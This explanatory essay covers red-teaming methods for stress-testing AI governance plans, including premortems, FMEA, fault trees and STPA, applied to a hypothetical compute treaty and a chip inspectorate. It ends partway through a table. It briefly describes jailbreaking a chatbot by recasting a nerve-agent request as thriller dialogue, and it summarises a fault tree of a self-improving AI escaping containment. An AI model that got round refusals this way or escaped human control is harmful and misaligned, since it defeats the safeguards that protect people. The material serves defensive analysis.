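# Red-teaming methods for stress-testing AI strategy and governance plans

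## What is red-teaming of a strategy, and how does it differ from red-teaming a model?

Red-teaming means assigning people to challenge an organisation's own plans, assumptions or systems, so that it finds weaknesses before an opponent or an accident exposes them. The term comes from the armed forces. Intelligence agencies, computer-security specialists and AI developers later adopted it with somewhat different meanings. In AI, it now usually means attacking a model by trying to make it produce something its developer has forbidden.

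The older practice of testing a strategy for ways it could fail is also useful in AI, because companies, researchers and campaign groups now publish AI transition plans. These are proposals for how governments or companies should get from today's AI to superintelligence, or hold it back, without catastrophe. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

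### From war games to computer break-ins

The "red" in red-teaming goes back to the Prussian army's *Kriegsspiel* ("wargame"), a tabletop game with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, date the army's adoption of the game to 1812, while Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, gives 1824. The dates probably differ because they refer to two versions of the game, one by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and a later one by his son. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

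Intelligence agencies needed a rival reading of evidence their analysts already agreed on. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts had concluded unanimously that Arab troop movements posed no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to argue against the prevailing view, as Majumdar and colleagues recount. American counterparts include the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outsiders reinterpreted evidence about Soviet forces, and the Red Cell that the CIA created after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

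In computer security, the target was a machine. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace concern about computer security to the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, which let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. RAND staff working for the government tried to bypass the security controls of early systems, and a panel working for the US Air Force reported in 1972 that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time.

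Eligible Receiver, a US exercise in June 1997, combined a strategy game with a break-in. According to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, the attacks on power grids and emergency telephone systems in eight cities took place only as a tabletop game, but a red team from the National Security Agency actually took control of computers at US Pacific Command. The break-in showed directly that those computers could be compromised, while the game's findings about the grids were only as sound as its writers' assumptions.

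A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, later brought these activities under one definition. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) defines a red team as one that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions, whether by playing an adversary, acting as devil's advocate or supplying independent judgement. The team may work at the tactical level, against units in training, or at the strategic level, against an organisation's assumptions and visions. The task force's example of a devil's advocate was the 1998 committee on the ballistic missile threat, led by Donald Rumsfeld, which examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. The task force also singled out activities that an organisation has little chance to try out first, such as looking after nuclear weapons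 that it cannot test. AI transition plans are similarly hard to rehearse.

British officials still use the broad meaning. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as one whose objective is to subject an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge". The ministry calls a group that takes on the viewpoint of an adversary or another key party a red cell, and notes that people often confuse the two terms. The UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook* notice recommends the handbook's approach to civilian departments. Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and red teaming* (2023) describes a defence ministry office, SONAC, that has independent people test strategies before the ministry implements them.

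### How AI developers narrowed the term

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces how the term came into use in AI, drawing on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 to look for security holes and other failures, such as offensive or false output. In 2020 a report by OpenAI and partners from universities, industry and non-profit groups still described red-teaming as a search for problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system". Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In October 2023 the Biden administration issued an executive order, which the next administration revoked, defining AI red-teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities "in an AI system".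 That definition no longer included plans and organisations.

Singh and colleagues describe most exercises as following the same steps. Organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the model and test later ones. Eliciting the behaviour mostly means writing prompts, by hand or automatically. Not all practitioners accept this approach. One cybersecurity practitioner told the researchers, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models"; he saw it as telling clients that they needed a risk assessment. Another reported the opposite complaint, that security people do not regard tests of fairness or transparency as red-teaming.

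Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking that helped an organisation decide whether a project should go ahead, and that a company that tests only a finished model has skipped this step. They would keep attacks on the model, which they call micro-level red-teaming, and add a macro level that covers seven stages of an AI system's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI, what motives drive the project and what new problems it might create.

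The paper's history of the term is simpler than the historical record. Tiger teams were breaking into finished machines by 1972, and the red side's role in *Kriegsspiel* was to fight a battle. AI developers therefore adopted one established meaning of the word and dropped another. The paper's practical complaint still holds, since a company can attack its model for months without anybody asking whether its plans for the model make sense. But the proposed remedy, macro-level red-teaming, doesn't extend to public policy. It examines a single AI system and its surroundings, whereas a treaty or a national strategy has to work across many companies and states at once.

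### Strategic and technical red-teaming

Strategic red-teaming is an organised attempt, made before a plan or policy is carried out, to find how it could fail. Technical red-teaming is an attack on an AI model or system to find inputs or situations in which it misbehaves. In addition to formal red teams, the UK Ministry of Defence now promotes a "red team mindset", a habit of quick self-criticism in everyday work, partly because formal teams take time and resources to set up. The habit may be useful, but unlike an organised exercise, it leaves no findings for others to examine.

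When red-teaming a model, a tester might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and get a refusal, then rewrite the request as dialogue for a thriller and get an answer. The developer can reproduce the failure with the same prompt, retrain the model, and check whether the prompt still works.

Suppose a government plans to license every training run (the computation that produces a model) above a fixed amount of computing power. A red team points out that training methods grow more efficient, so a developer could eventually build an equally dangerous model below the limit. The government might respond by lowering the limit each year. Nobody can observe the same ten years under both rules to check whether the red team was right.

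In strategic red-teaming, a finding is a red team's specific claim that a plan fails, or is likely to fail, in a stated way. "The limit stops catching dangerous models once training becomes ten times cheaper" is a finding, but "the treaty is unrealistic" is too vague to count. When a tester red-teams a model, anyone can check the result against a ground truth, an independent fact that shows whether it is right, because the prompt either works or does not. The red team's finding about the licence has no ground truth at the time the government must decide. Observers can look instead at uptake, which is whether the plan's owners changed it because of the finding. But uptake only shows whether the finding persuaded the owners, who may adopt a mistaken finding or ignore a sound one. The lack of ground truth also makes it harder to recognise a captured red team, one whose sponsor, selection or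 own agenda shapes its conclusions.

*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) distinguishes the two practices by what they examine. AI red-teaming examines a model's outputs and robustness, while strategic assumption testing examines the propositions that must be true for a strategy to succeed. Janssen places governance red-teaming between them, as a practice that tests whether oversight bodies and controls work under adversarial conditions. He is writing about company boards deciding whether to adopt AI. In a plan to govern AI, however, the oversight bodies are part of the strategy, so a strategic red team has to examine them too.

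A plan may itself rely on technical red-teaming to reveal when a model has become dangerous. The strategic red team then examines whether those tests would reveal the danger in time.

### The parts of a plan

Breaking a plan into parts makes it easier to say how it could fail. In a more ambitious version of the licensing scheme, for example, a group of states bans training runs above a limit until researchers can show that larger models are safe, and sends inspectors to data centres to enforce the ban.

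The goal is the outcome the plan is supposed to bring about. It can be too vague for anyone to tell whether the states have reached it, as "safe" probably is here. It can also be wrong, if models below the limit are already dangerous enough to cause the catastrophe. The actors are the people and institutions that have to carry out the plan. An actor may lack the power or motive to play its part, or the plan may leave out somebody who matters, such as a state that never joins.

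The red team next checks the sequence of steps. A step can depend on something that only a later step supplies. For example, inspections might begin before the states have agreed on a register of AI chips. A step can also take longer than the time available.

A load-bearing assumption is a premise whose falsity would make the plan fail. In the example, one such premise is that inspectors can find a hidden data centre. The assumption may be false or merely lack evidence, and often nobody has written it down. Janssen proposes a register that gives each assumption an observable condition that would make it false and a grade for its evidence: documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. The grades describe only how well the evidence supports a premise, and he warns against reading them as probabilities of success. Janssen designed the scheme for boards that have to approve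 an organisation's AI strategy, and says it still needs validation in practice. But the distinction between an asserted and a tested premise is useful without the rest of the scheme.

A trigger is an event that starts a step in the plan, such as a test result that obliges a company to stop training. Triggers can be ambiguous or come too late, and a company that chooses its own test can keep the trigger from ever firing. The fallback is what the actors do if the main plan fails. Some plans have no fallback. A less obvious flaw is a fallback that depends on the same assumption as the main plan. For example, threatening sanctions against secret data centres does not help if inspectors cannot find them.

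### Plans for the transition to superintelligence

Plans range from treaty drafts to company policies. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaigning organisation ControlAI published in 2024, calls for a 20-year ban on developing superintelligence, during which states would build international institutions and scientists would work out how to make advanced AI safe. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, presents its recommendations as a detailed scenario.

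The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has drafted an international agreement. Its signatories would restrict large training runs and monitor the chips they require. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. States would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and fear of sabotage would restrain them all.

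An AI company's safety framework is a policy it writes for itself. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for in its models and which safeguards it intends to apply when it finds them.

### The methods

Singh and colleagues divide established red-teaming into three types. Alternative analysis builds the best case for a different interpretation, simulations act out hypothetical conditions, and vulnerability probes collect evidence of how a real system breaks. A plan that nobody has carried out offers little to probe, so strategic red teams rely mainly on alternative analysis and simulation. They can also borrow from safety engineering, which Singh and colleagues note overlaps with older red-teaming in its attention to human and organisational causes of accidents.

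The table sets out the main methods that people have used or proposed for plans to govern AI.

| Method | Who does it | Input | Output | Flaw it is suited to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | People who know the plan, often its own team | The plan, and the premise that it has already failed | Explanations of the failure | Causes of failure that people overlooked or kept to themselves |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Safety analysts with subject specialists | A list of the plan's parts | A table of how each part can fail and with what effect, ranked for attention | A weak individual part |
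| Fault tree | Safety analysts with subject specialists | One unwanted event | A diagram working back to the combinations of causes that produce it | Several safeguards with a common cause of failure |
| Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Safety analysts with subject specialists | A map of controllers, commands and feedback | Hazardous commands and gaps in feedback | Poor coordination, even when no part breaks |
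| Scenario scrutiny | The plan's authors or its critics | The plan and a realistic starting point | A plausible, detailed story in which actors carry out the plan and it works | Missing or implausible steps |
| Tabletop exercise | Players in the roles of governments, companies and others, with a facilitator | A scenario and a set of roles | A record of moves and discussion | Actors who respond differently from what the plan assumes |
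| Adversarial collaboration | People who disagree, under agreed rules | A disputed claim | A statement of what evidence would settle the dispute | A contested load-bearing assumption |
| Outside review | Experts or organisations independent of the plan's owner | The plan, sometimes with internal evidence | A critique, a set of grades or recommendations | Vague commitments and unsupported claims |
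| Language-model critic | A person who instructs a language model | The text of the plan, or a role to play | Objections, or an adversary's simulated moves | Contradictions, omissions and exploitable rules |

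## Does imagining that a plan has failed reveal more of its flaws?

A premortem requires only a plan, the people who know it and a few hours, so it is probably one of the least demanding ways to red-team a strategy. Gary Klein, a cognitive psychologist, devised the method for project teams and named it after the medical postmortem. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that a premortem lowers people's confidence in a plan, but much weaker evidence that it leads to a better plan, which matters more.

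### The procedure and the reasons for it

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person writes down alone every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and the team keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
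5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, describes a longer version in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017). Facilitators forbid talking during the writing, which can last 20 minutes, because in ordinary brainstorming the loudest people tend to lead and the others follow. They may also invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. The whole team then proposes a response to each risk and can vote on which risks worry it most. EFCOG recommends holding the session early, when naming a risk sounds less like an attack on a colleague.

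A premortem uses what psychologists call prospective hindsight, in which people imagine that an event has already happened and then explain it. Reviewers ask what did go wrong with the plan, rather than what might go wrong, as they would in a normal review. One reason to expect the method to work is that once people take the failure as certain, they can stop arguing about whether it will happen and look for causes.

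The other reason is social. Somebody who criticises a plan in a meeting may look disloyal, but a premortem gives everybody the job of finding fault, not just one devil's advocate. Klein recalls a project to supply algorithms to military air-campaign planners. A team member who had kept silent throughout a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that the software would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a faster shortcut already, which they had been reluctant to mention.

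McDermott (2023) describes the same reluctance at a class that Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave participants time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed that the order of events was odd. Such stories make the social explanation believable, but they come from the method's inventor and an admirer, and we can't use them to estimate how often a premortem gets people to speak.

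### The 30% claim

Advocates of the premortem often cite a figure of 30%. Klein wrote that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But in their paper, *Back to the Future*, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their experiment does not support the word "correctly". Whether the event was certain also made more difference than whether it lay in the past or the future.

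Some later accounts depart further from the original result. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) recommends premortems to designers and repeats the 30% figure much as Klein gave it. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health study, describes the 30% as a gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* tells readers that they have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which is a different quantity.

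Suppose a team lists ten problems in an ordinary review and thirteen in a premortem. The increase matches the 30% figure, but the team has learned nothing more about the plan's flaws if the three extra problems are far-fetched or restate others on the list.

Even the increase in the number of reasons for failure depends on what the premortem is compared with. Experimenters at Michigan Technological University compared it with a worst-case exercise. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced, though the reasons fell into different categories. In a later experiment, 82 participants evaluated an unfamiliar, more complex plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. Asking people to think about failure in almost any form may therefore give part of the premortem's benefit.

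### Lower confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to each use one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 influenza. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. This rebound could be a problem for real teams, who may leave a premortem reassured because they have written an answer to every flaw, whether or not the answers would work.

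In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in confidence with a much smaller plan. They told 53 students to imagine an email from the university giving them five days to change their password after a possible security breach. The students rated their confidence in a plan from 0 to 100, then explained why the plan had completely failed, explained why it had completely succeeded, or did an unrelated task as a control. Confidence fell more in the failure group than in the others (d = 0.81, by convention a large effect), and only that group differed from the control group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, individual and group premortems had about the same effect on confidence.

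Keysor and colleagues conclude that a small change in procedure produced better ideas, but the results they present are about the students' confidence and how well they felt they understood the plan. They left assessing the quality of the reasons and solutions to later studies.

Lowering people's confidence in a plan is an improvement only if they were overconfident. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) treats good calibration as the aim, which means that people's confidence matches how often they are right. If a government is 90% sure that a treaty will work and the actual chance is 50%, it should become less sure. But if the actual chance is 90%, the same exercise could lead the government to drop a good policy. Neither the lockdown experiment nor the password experiment compared the students' confidence with outcomes, because both plans were hypothetical.

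The leader's announcement that the plan has failed may itself lower confidence in the plan, regardless of the flaws the team finds. Fischhoff and Beyth described a tendency they called "creeping determinism": people who hear that an event has happened judge it to have been more likely than people who have to predict it do. Their result concerns reported events, and an imagined failure may have a weaker effect. Still, it's a reason not to treat a fall in confidence as a measure of how many flaws the team found.

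It might help a team reviewing a plan to imagine both that the plan failed and that it succeeded when most people expected failure, and to ask why in each case. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a paper on forecasting with language models, includes a similar premortem prompt, in which the model explains why the consensus forecast turned out too high and then why it turned out too low. In scenario scrutiny, reviewers imagine success from the start and put much more weight on explaining it.

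### Better plans and better results

The most relevant laboratory test, described by Collins, is Gallop and Bischoff's (2016) comparison of premortems with brainstorming. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two techniques. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility and the changes for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as good only if it scored above 70 on both scales.

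The premortem teams found more good risks and proposed better changes. They also did better at finding risks that had caught the real project by surprise. The researchers had taken the scenario from a historical case, so the panel had something close to ground truth, which most tests of strategic red-teaming lack. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on this comparison, reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

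This is good evidence, but the experiment was small, since 101 people in teams of that size make 17 to 25 teams. The cause of the gain is also uncertain. Klein's procedure combines imagining a failure with a period of silent writing, and Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer distinct ideas than people working alone. If the premortem teams wrote in silence first, some of their advantage may have come from that rather than from imagining failure.

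A field experiment went further and measured what happened when people carried out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University (52 in a later account of what appears to be the same study) worked in small teams on six unfamiliar physical challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the rest. Teams made significantly fewer errors and got stuck on one approach less often when they used the premortem, and they took no longer overall. The cadets could act on a flaw and see the result within minutes, which people drafting a treaty can rarely do.

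The largest set of studies is less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. They predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad outcome and explained it (a premortem). Others imagined a good outcome (a "preparade"), imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade. But people who did it were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and no more likely to act to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction.

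The participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, and a basketball fan has no control over the playoffs. A team that can rewrite its plan has more reason to act. Even so, the finding points to a likely weakness in a premortem of an AI transition plan. The people who wrote the plan can list many ways that hostile governments and reckless companies could make it fail without considering flaws in their own drafting.

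Across the experiments, premortems most consistently lowered confidence. In several, they also produced longer lists of reasons, depending on what they were compared with. The torpedo and cadet experiments offer promising evidence that premortems improve plans or results, but both were small and neither involved anything like a national strategy. The research community is also small. Klein helped run the lockdown experiment, and Veinott worked on both that study and the password experiments.

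### Premortems of real projects and strategies

EFCOG counted 1,232 risks in records of 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. Sessions yielded 11 to 60 risks each and lasted about three hours on average. Project teams entered 425 risks in their official risk registers, 313 of them (74%) from premortems. EFCOG concluded that the technique finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques.

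The data don't establish that imagining failure reveals more flaws. The premortem came first, so it collected the obvious risks, which another method might also have caught, and a risk listed in the register was not necessarily real. The later reviews, which went through each project activity by activity, added 112 risks that the premortem had missed, and about the same proportion of these were serious as in the premortem.

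Defence strategy is closer to AI governance. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe an outside red team that Miller led from 2002 to 2007 to review military concepts and strategies for the US defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff. They write that the premortem taught the red team and the sponsors something new in each of a couple of dozen reviews. They also warn that opponents inside the government can use the list of failures to attack the strategy, that somebody may leak the list, and that participants may weaken the plan in a futile attempt to remove every risk.

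For these reasons, Miller and Rosenblum held their premortems in a trusted group and kept no written record. Secrecy may well have made the participants more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from examining the findings or seeing which strategies changed because of them.

None of these cases involves a plan for AI. Governments and AI companies may also have run premortems on their plans without publishing the results.

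When people do act on a premortem, the changes may be modest. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's guess that a premortem held just before a plan's adoption would lead people to adjust the plan but not abandon it. Those adjustments are well worth a few hours' work if the plan is basically sound, but they will not save a plan that depends on a false assumption.

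### A premortem of a compute-reporting treaty

Suppose a dozen states draft a treaty on the computing power that developers use to train AI models. The treaty requires companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations to a joint registry 60 days before it starts. The registry's analysts assess each report and warn governments about runs that could produce a dangerous model.

The facilitator tells the drafters that it is 2032 and the treaty has failed. A company has released a model that helped criminals shut down several countries' power grids, and the registry learned of the model from the news. The drafters write in silence for ten minutes. Most of their first answers are too vague to act on, so the facilitator asks who did what, which part of the treaty allowed it and what evidence would show whether this could happen.

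| Reason as first written | Checkable version | Check before signing |
|---|---|---|
| "Companies cheated" | A company divides a run among three sites, and the treaty counts compute separately at each site | Read the draft's definition of a training run |
| "The registry was too slow" | Companies file more than 60 reports a month, and the analysts can assess only 60 | Estimate the number of runs above the limit and time analysts on sample reports |
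| "Governments didn't take it seriously" | At least one member state has no law that obliges companies to report | Ask lawyers in each state to identify the law |
| "Nobody wanted to accuse an ally" | A government learns of an ally's unreported run and stays silent until training ends | No document can settle this |

The complaint that companies cheated could mean, for example, that a company wanted to use 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the limit, and divided the work equally among three data centres so that each performed 0.8 × 10²⁶ and fell below it. The drafters can then ask the neutral question of whether the treaty adds up the compute that one run uses at different sites. If it does, they can rule out this version of the complaint. If not, they can close the loophole with a new definition, although the registry would still need some way to learn that the three sites were working on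 the same model.

The complaint about slowness can be checked with arithmetic. If the registry has six analysts, each report takes one analyst two working days and a month has 20 working days, the registry can assess 6 × 20 ÷ 2 = 60 reports a month. With 90 reports arriving each month, the backlog would grow by 30 a month, and after a few months some training runs would begin before anyone had read the reports on them.

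As first written, these reasons mostly attributed the plan's failure to companies and governments, much as participants in the studies by Gandhi and colleagues blamed luck. The checkable versions attribute it to a definition, a staffing level and a missing law, all of which the plan's drafters can address.

They still have to decide which problems deserve attention, and whether the remaining risks are worse than having no treaty. Klein now teaches a variation of the pre-mortem for each decision in *The Power of Pre-mortems*, his online course from ShadowBox Training. One ranks failures, and the other weighs the risks of a plan against those of inaction.

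The reason about allies stays unresolved. The drafters can make it more specific, and they could ask former diplomats how governments have behaved in similar disputes, but they can't learn from the text what a government would do. They should record that the treaty relies on an assumption about allies without good evidence for it, and decide whether the treaty can survive if that assumption is false.

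## Can engineering hazard analysis be applied to AI governance?

A premortem collects the failures that people happen to think of, so it can miss some, as the premortems at the Savannah River Site did. Safety engineers have long worked more systematically, checking every part of a system, or every command within it, even where no one suspects a problem.

Analysts can apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault trees and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to AI governance plans. The logic of these engineering methods carries over fairly well, but the numbers used with them mostly don't, because nobody has records of how often AI inspectorates fail.

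### A chip inspectorate

Suppose a country wants no training run to exceed 10²⁶ operations and sets up an inspectorate to enforce the limit. Companies must register the AI chips they own or rent. Inspectors visit data centres and count the chips, analysts estimate how much computing power each site could put into one run, and the chief inspector can order a run to stop. A company may continue a run until such an order takes effect. To stop a run that is heading over the limit, the country needs five things to go right:

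1. The site's chips are on the register.
2. The inspectors count them correctly.
3. The analysts recognise that the run will pass the limit.
4. The chief inspector issues a stop order in time.
5. The company obeys the order.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, trace FMEA and fault trees back to military technology, from the 1940s onwards, and to the Apollo missions. In an FMEA, analysts list the parts of a system and write down how each could fail and what would follow. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how likely it is) and for detection, where 10 means that people are very unlikely to notice the failure before it does harm. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

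risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Analysts then deal with the highest numbers first. The table shows three rows for the inspectorate, with invented scores.

| Part | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | A company keeps chips at an undeclared site | Nobody examines the run | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
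| Chip count | Inspectors miss a few chips at a registered site | A run slightly over the limit goes ahead | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| Stop order | The company ignores the order | A dangerous model is finished in open defiance of the law | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The undeclared site ranks first, which seems right. But the small miscount, at 48, ranks above open defiance of the inspectorate, which is the worst failure in the table but scores only 40. Analysts with time for only two problems would work on the undeclared site and the miscount, and would not address the defiance.

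The formula goes wrong because the scores only rank failures. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. An attack made possible by a dangerous model could easily do thousands of times more harm than a run slightly over the limit. Small changes in scoring can also reverse the ranking. If one analyst gives the ignored order a detection score of 3 instead of 2, its total rises to 60 and it overtakes the miscount. The inspectorate has no data to show which score is correct.

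A simple fix is to look at every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 before calculating anything. The table is useful even without the last column, because the plan's owners have to write down what happens if each part fails. It does not show what happens when several parts fail together.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works back to its causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of the technique to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

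Gates join the events in the tree. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough to produce the event above it, while an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. A minimal cut set is a combination of causes that is just enough to produce the unwanted event, so if any one of them is removed, the rest are no longer sufficient.

The inspectorate's unwanted event is a run exceeding the limit. The country needs all five steps to work, so an OR gate joins the five possible failures, and each failure is a minimal cut set on its own. The plan's owners can see from this that none of the steps has a backup.

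Suppose they add a backup that requires electricity companies to report any customer using as much power as a large data centre. A run at an undeclared site now escapes notice only if the developer keeps its chips off the register and the electricity company fails to report the site. An AND gate joins these two failures, which together form one cut set. But if the law exempts military sites from both duties, a developer working at a military base avoids both safeguards. The exemption is then a cut set of its own, and the backup adds much less protection than it appears to.

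Engineers also use fault trees to calculate probabilities. If the original five steps are independent and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the plan would fail about two times in five.

Independence is a strong assumption for a government programme. Without it, if each of the five steps has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90. It is 0.90 if the same circumstances decide all the steps, so that they always hold or fail together, and 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.50 if no two ever fail on the same occasion.

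Political support is one likely source of dependence. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the government backs the inspectorate, and each step holds with probability 0.98 if it does and 0.58 if it doesn't. Each step is still 90% likely to hold overall, because 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90. But the chance that all five hold is now 0.8 × 0.98⁵ + 0.2 × 0.58⁵, or about 0.74 instead of 0.59.

The same dependence makes backups less reliable. Two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time both fail 1% of the time. If both rely on the government's support in the way just described, they both fail about 3.6% of the time (0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42²). Someone who simply multiplies probabilities may therefore be too pessimistic about a plan's chain of necessary steps and too optimistic about its backups. Readers of such estimates, including the AI Futures Project's for Plan A, need to know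 which events the estimators treated as independent.

Analysts can model dependence between events with a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event under each state of the events that influence it. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues warn that well-calibrated numbers for such a network are hard to get from specialists. They also point out a more basic problem with classical risk assessment, which assumes analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. One adaptation they describe gives bands of risk rather than exact probabilities and records the assumptions behind each estimate.

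### A fault tree of superintelligence catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe that begins with a "seed AI", a system able to improve itself repeatedly until it far exceeds human intelligence. The catastrophe requires six conditions:

- Superintelligence is achievable through self-improvement.
- People build a seed AI.
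- Containment fails, and the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- People try and fail, or do not try, to give it safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

This kind of catastrophe requires all six conditions, so preventing any one would prevent it. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

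They were also unsure about some of the logic, and marked those places with a gate labelled "AND/OR?". For example, developers could build safety measures into the seed AI before it starts improving itself, or take measures while it improves. Either might be enough, or safety might require both. If each independently has a 30% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 9% when either is enough and 51% when both are needed. An analyst who picked the wrong gate would misjudge the risk by a factor of more than five, even if the 30% estimates were accurate.

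AND and OR gates are easy to confuse, even in careful work. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they restate the condition with *and*.

Barrett and Baum's model includes review boards that could stop dangerous research projects or cut off their funds. They note that a board might misjudge a project, have no power over research abroad or never learn of a secret project. Their diagrams, however, show the boards only as boxes with arrows pointing to the events they might influence. To red-team a plan for such boards, an analyst would have to put the board's own failure at the top of a new fault tree and work back to its causes.

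### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Analysts using FMEA or fault trees mainly look for parts that can fail, but some accidents happen when no part has failed. Thomas (2018) gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that crashed at Warsaw in September 1993. Before the aircraft's software allowed the braking systems to work, it checked for two signs that the plane had landed: at least 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The plane touched down in a crosswind, one side first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway, so the reverse thrusters did not deploy for nine seconds. Two people died, although the software had operated as its designers intended.

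*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The computer registered the vibration as a touchdown and switched off the thrusters in mid-air. STPA treats accidents like this as failures of control, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the method on real systems. Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller (a person, an organisation or a program) sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands according to its process model, which is what it assumes about the process. That model can be wrong, as the lander computer's was.

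*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the method's four stages, which work as follows for the chip inspectorate.

The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as an attack that kills many people with the help of a model trained above the limit, or the mistaken closure of lawful research. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, such as a training run continuing above the limit. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint that the system has to enforce, which here is that no training run may continue above the limit.

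**Control structure.** Next they map who commands whom, and what each controller finds out in return.

| Controller | Commands it can give | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
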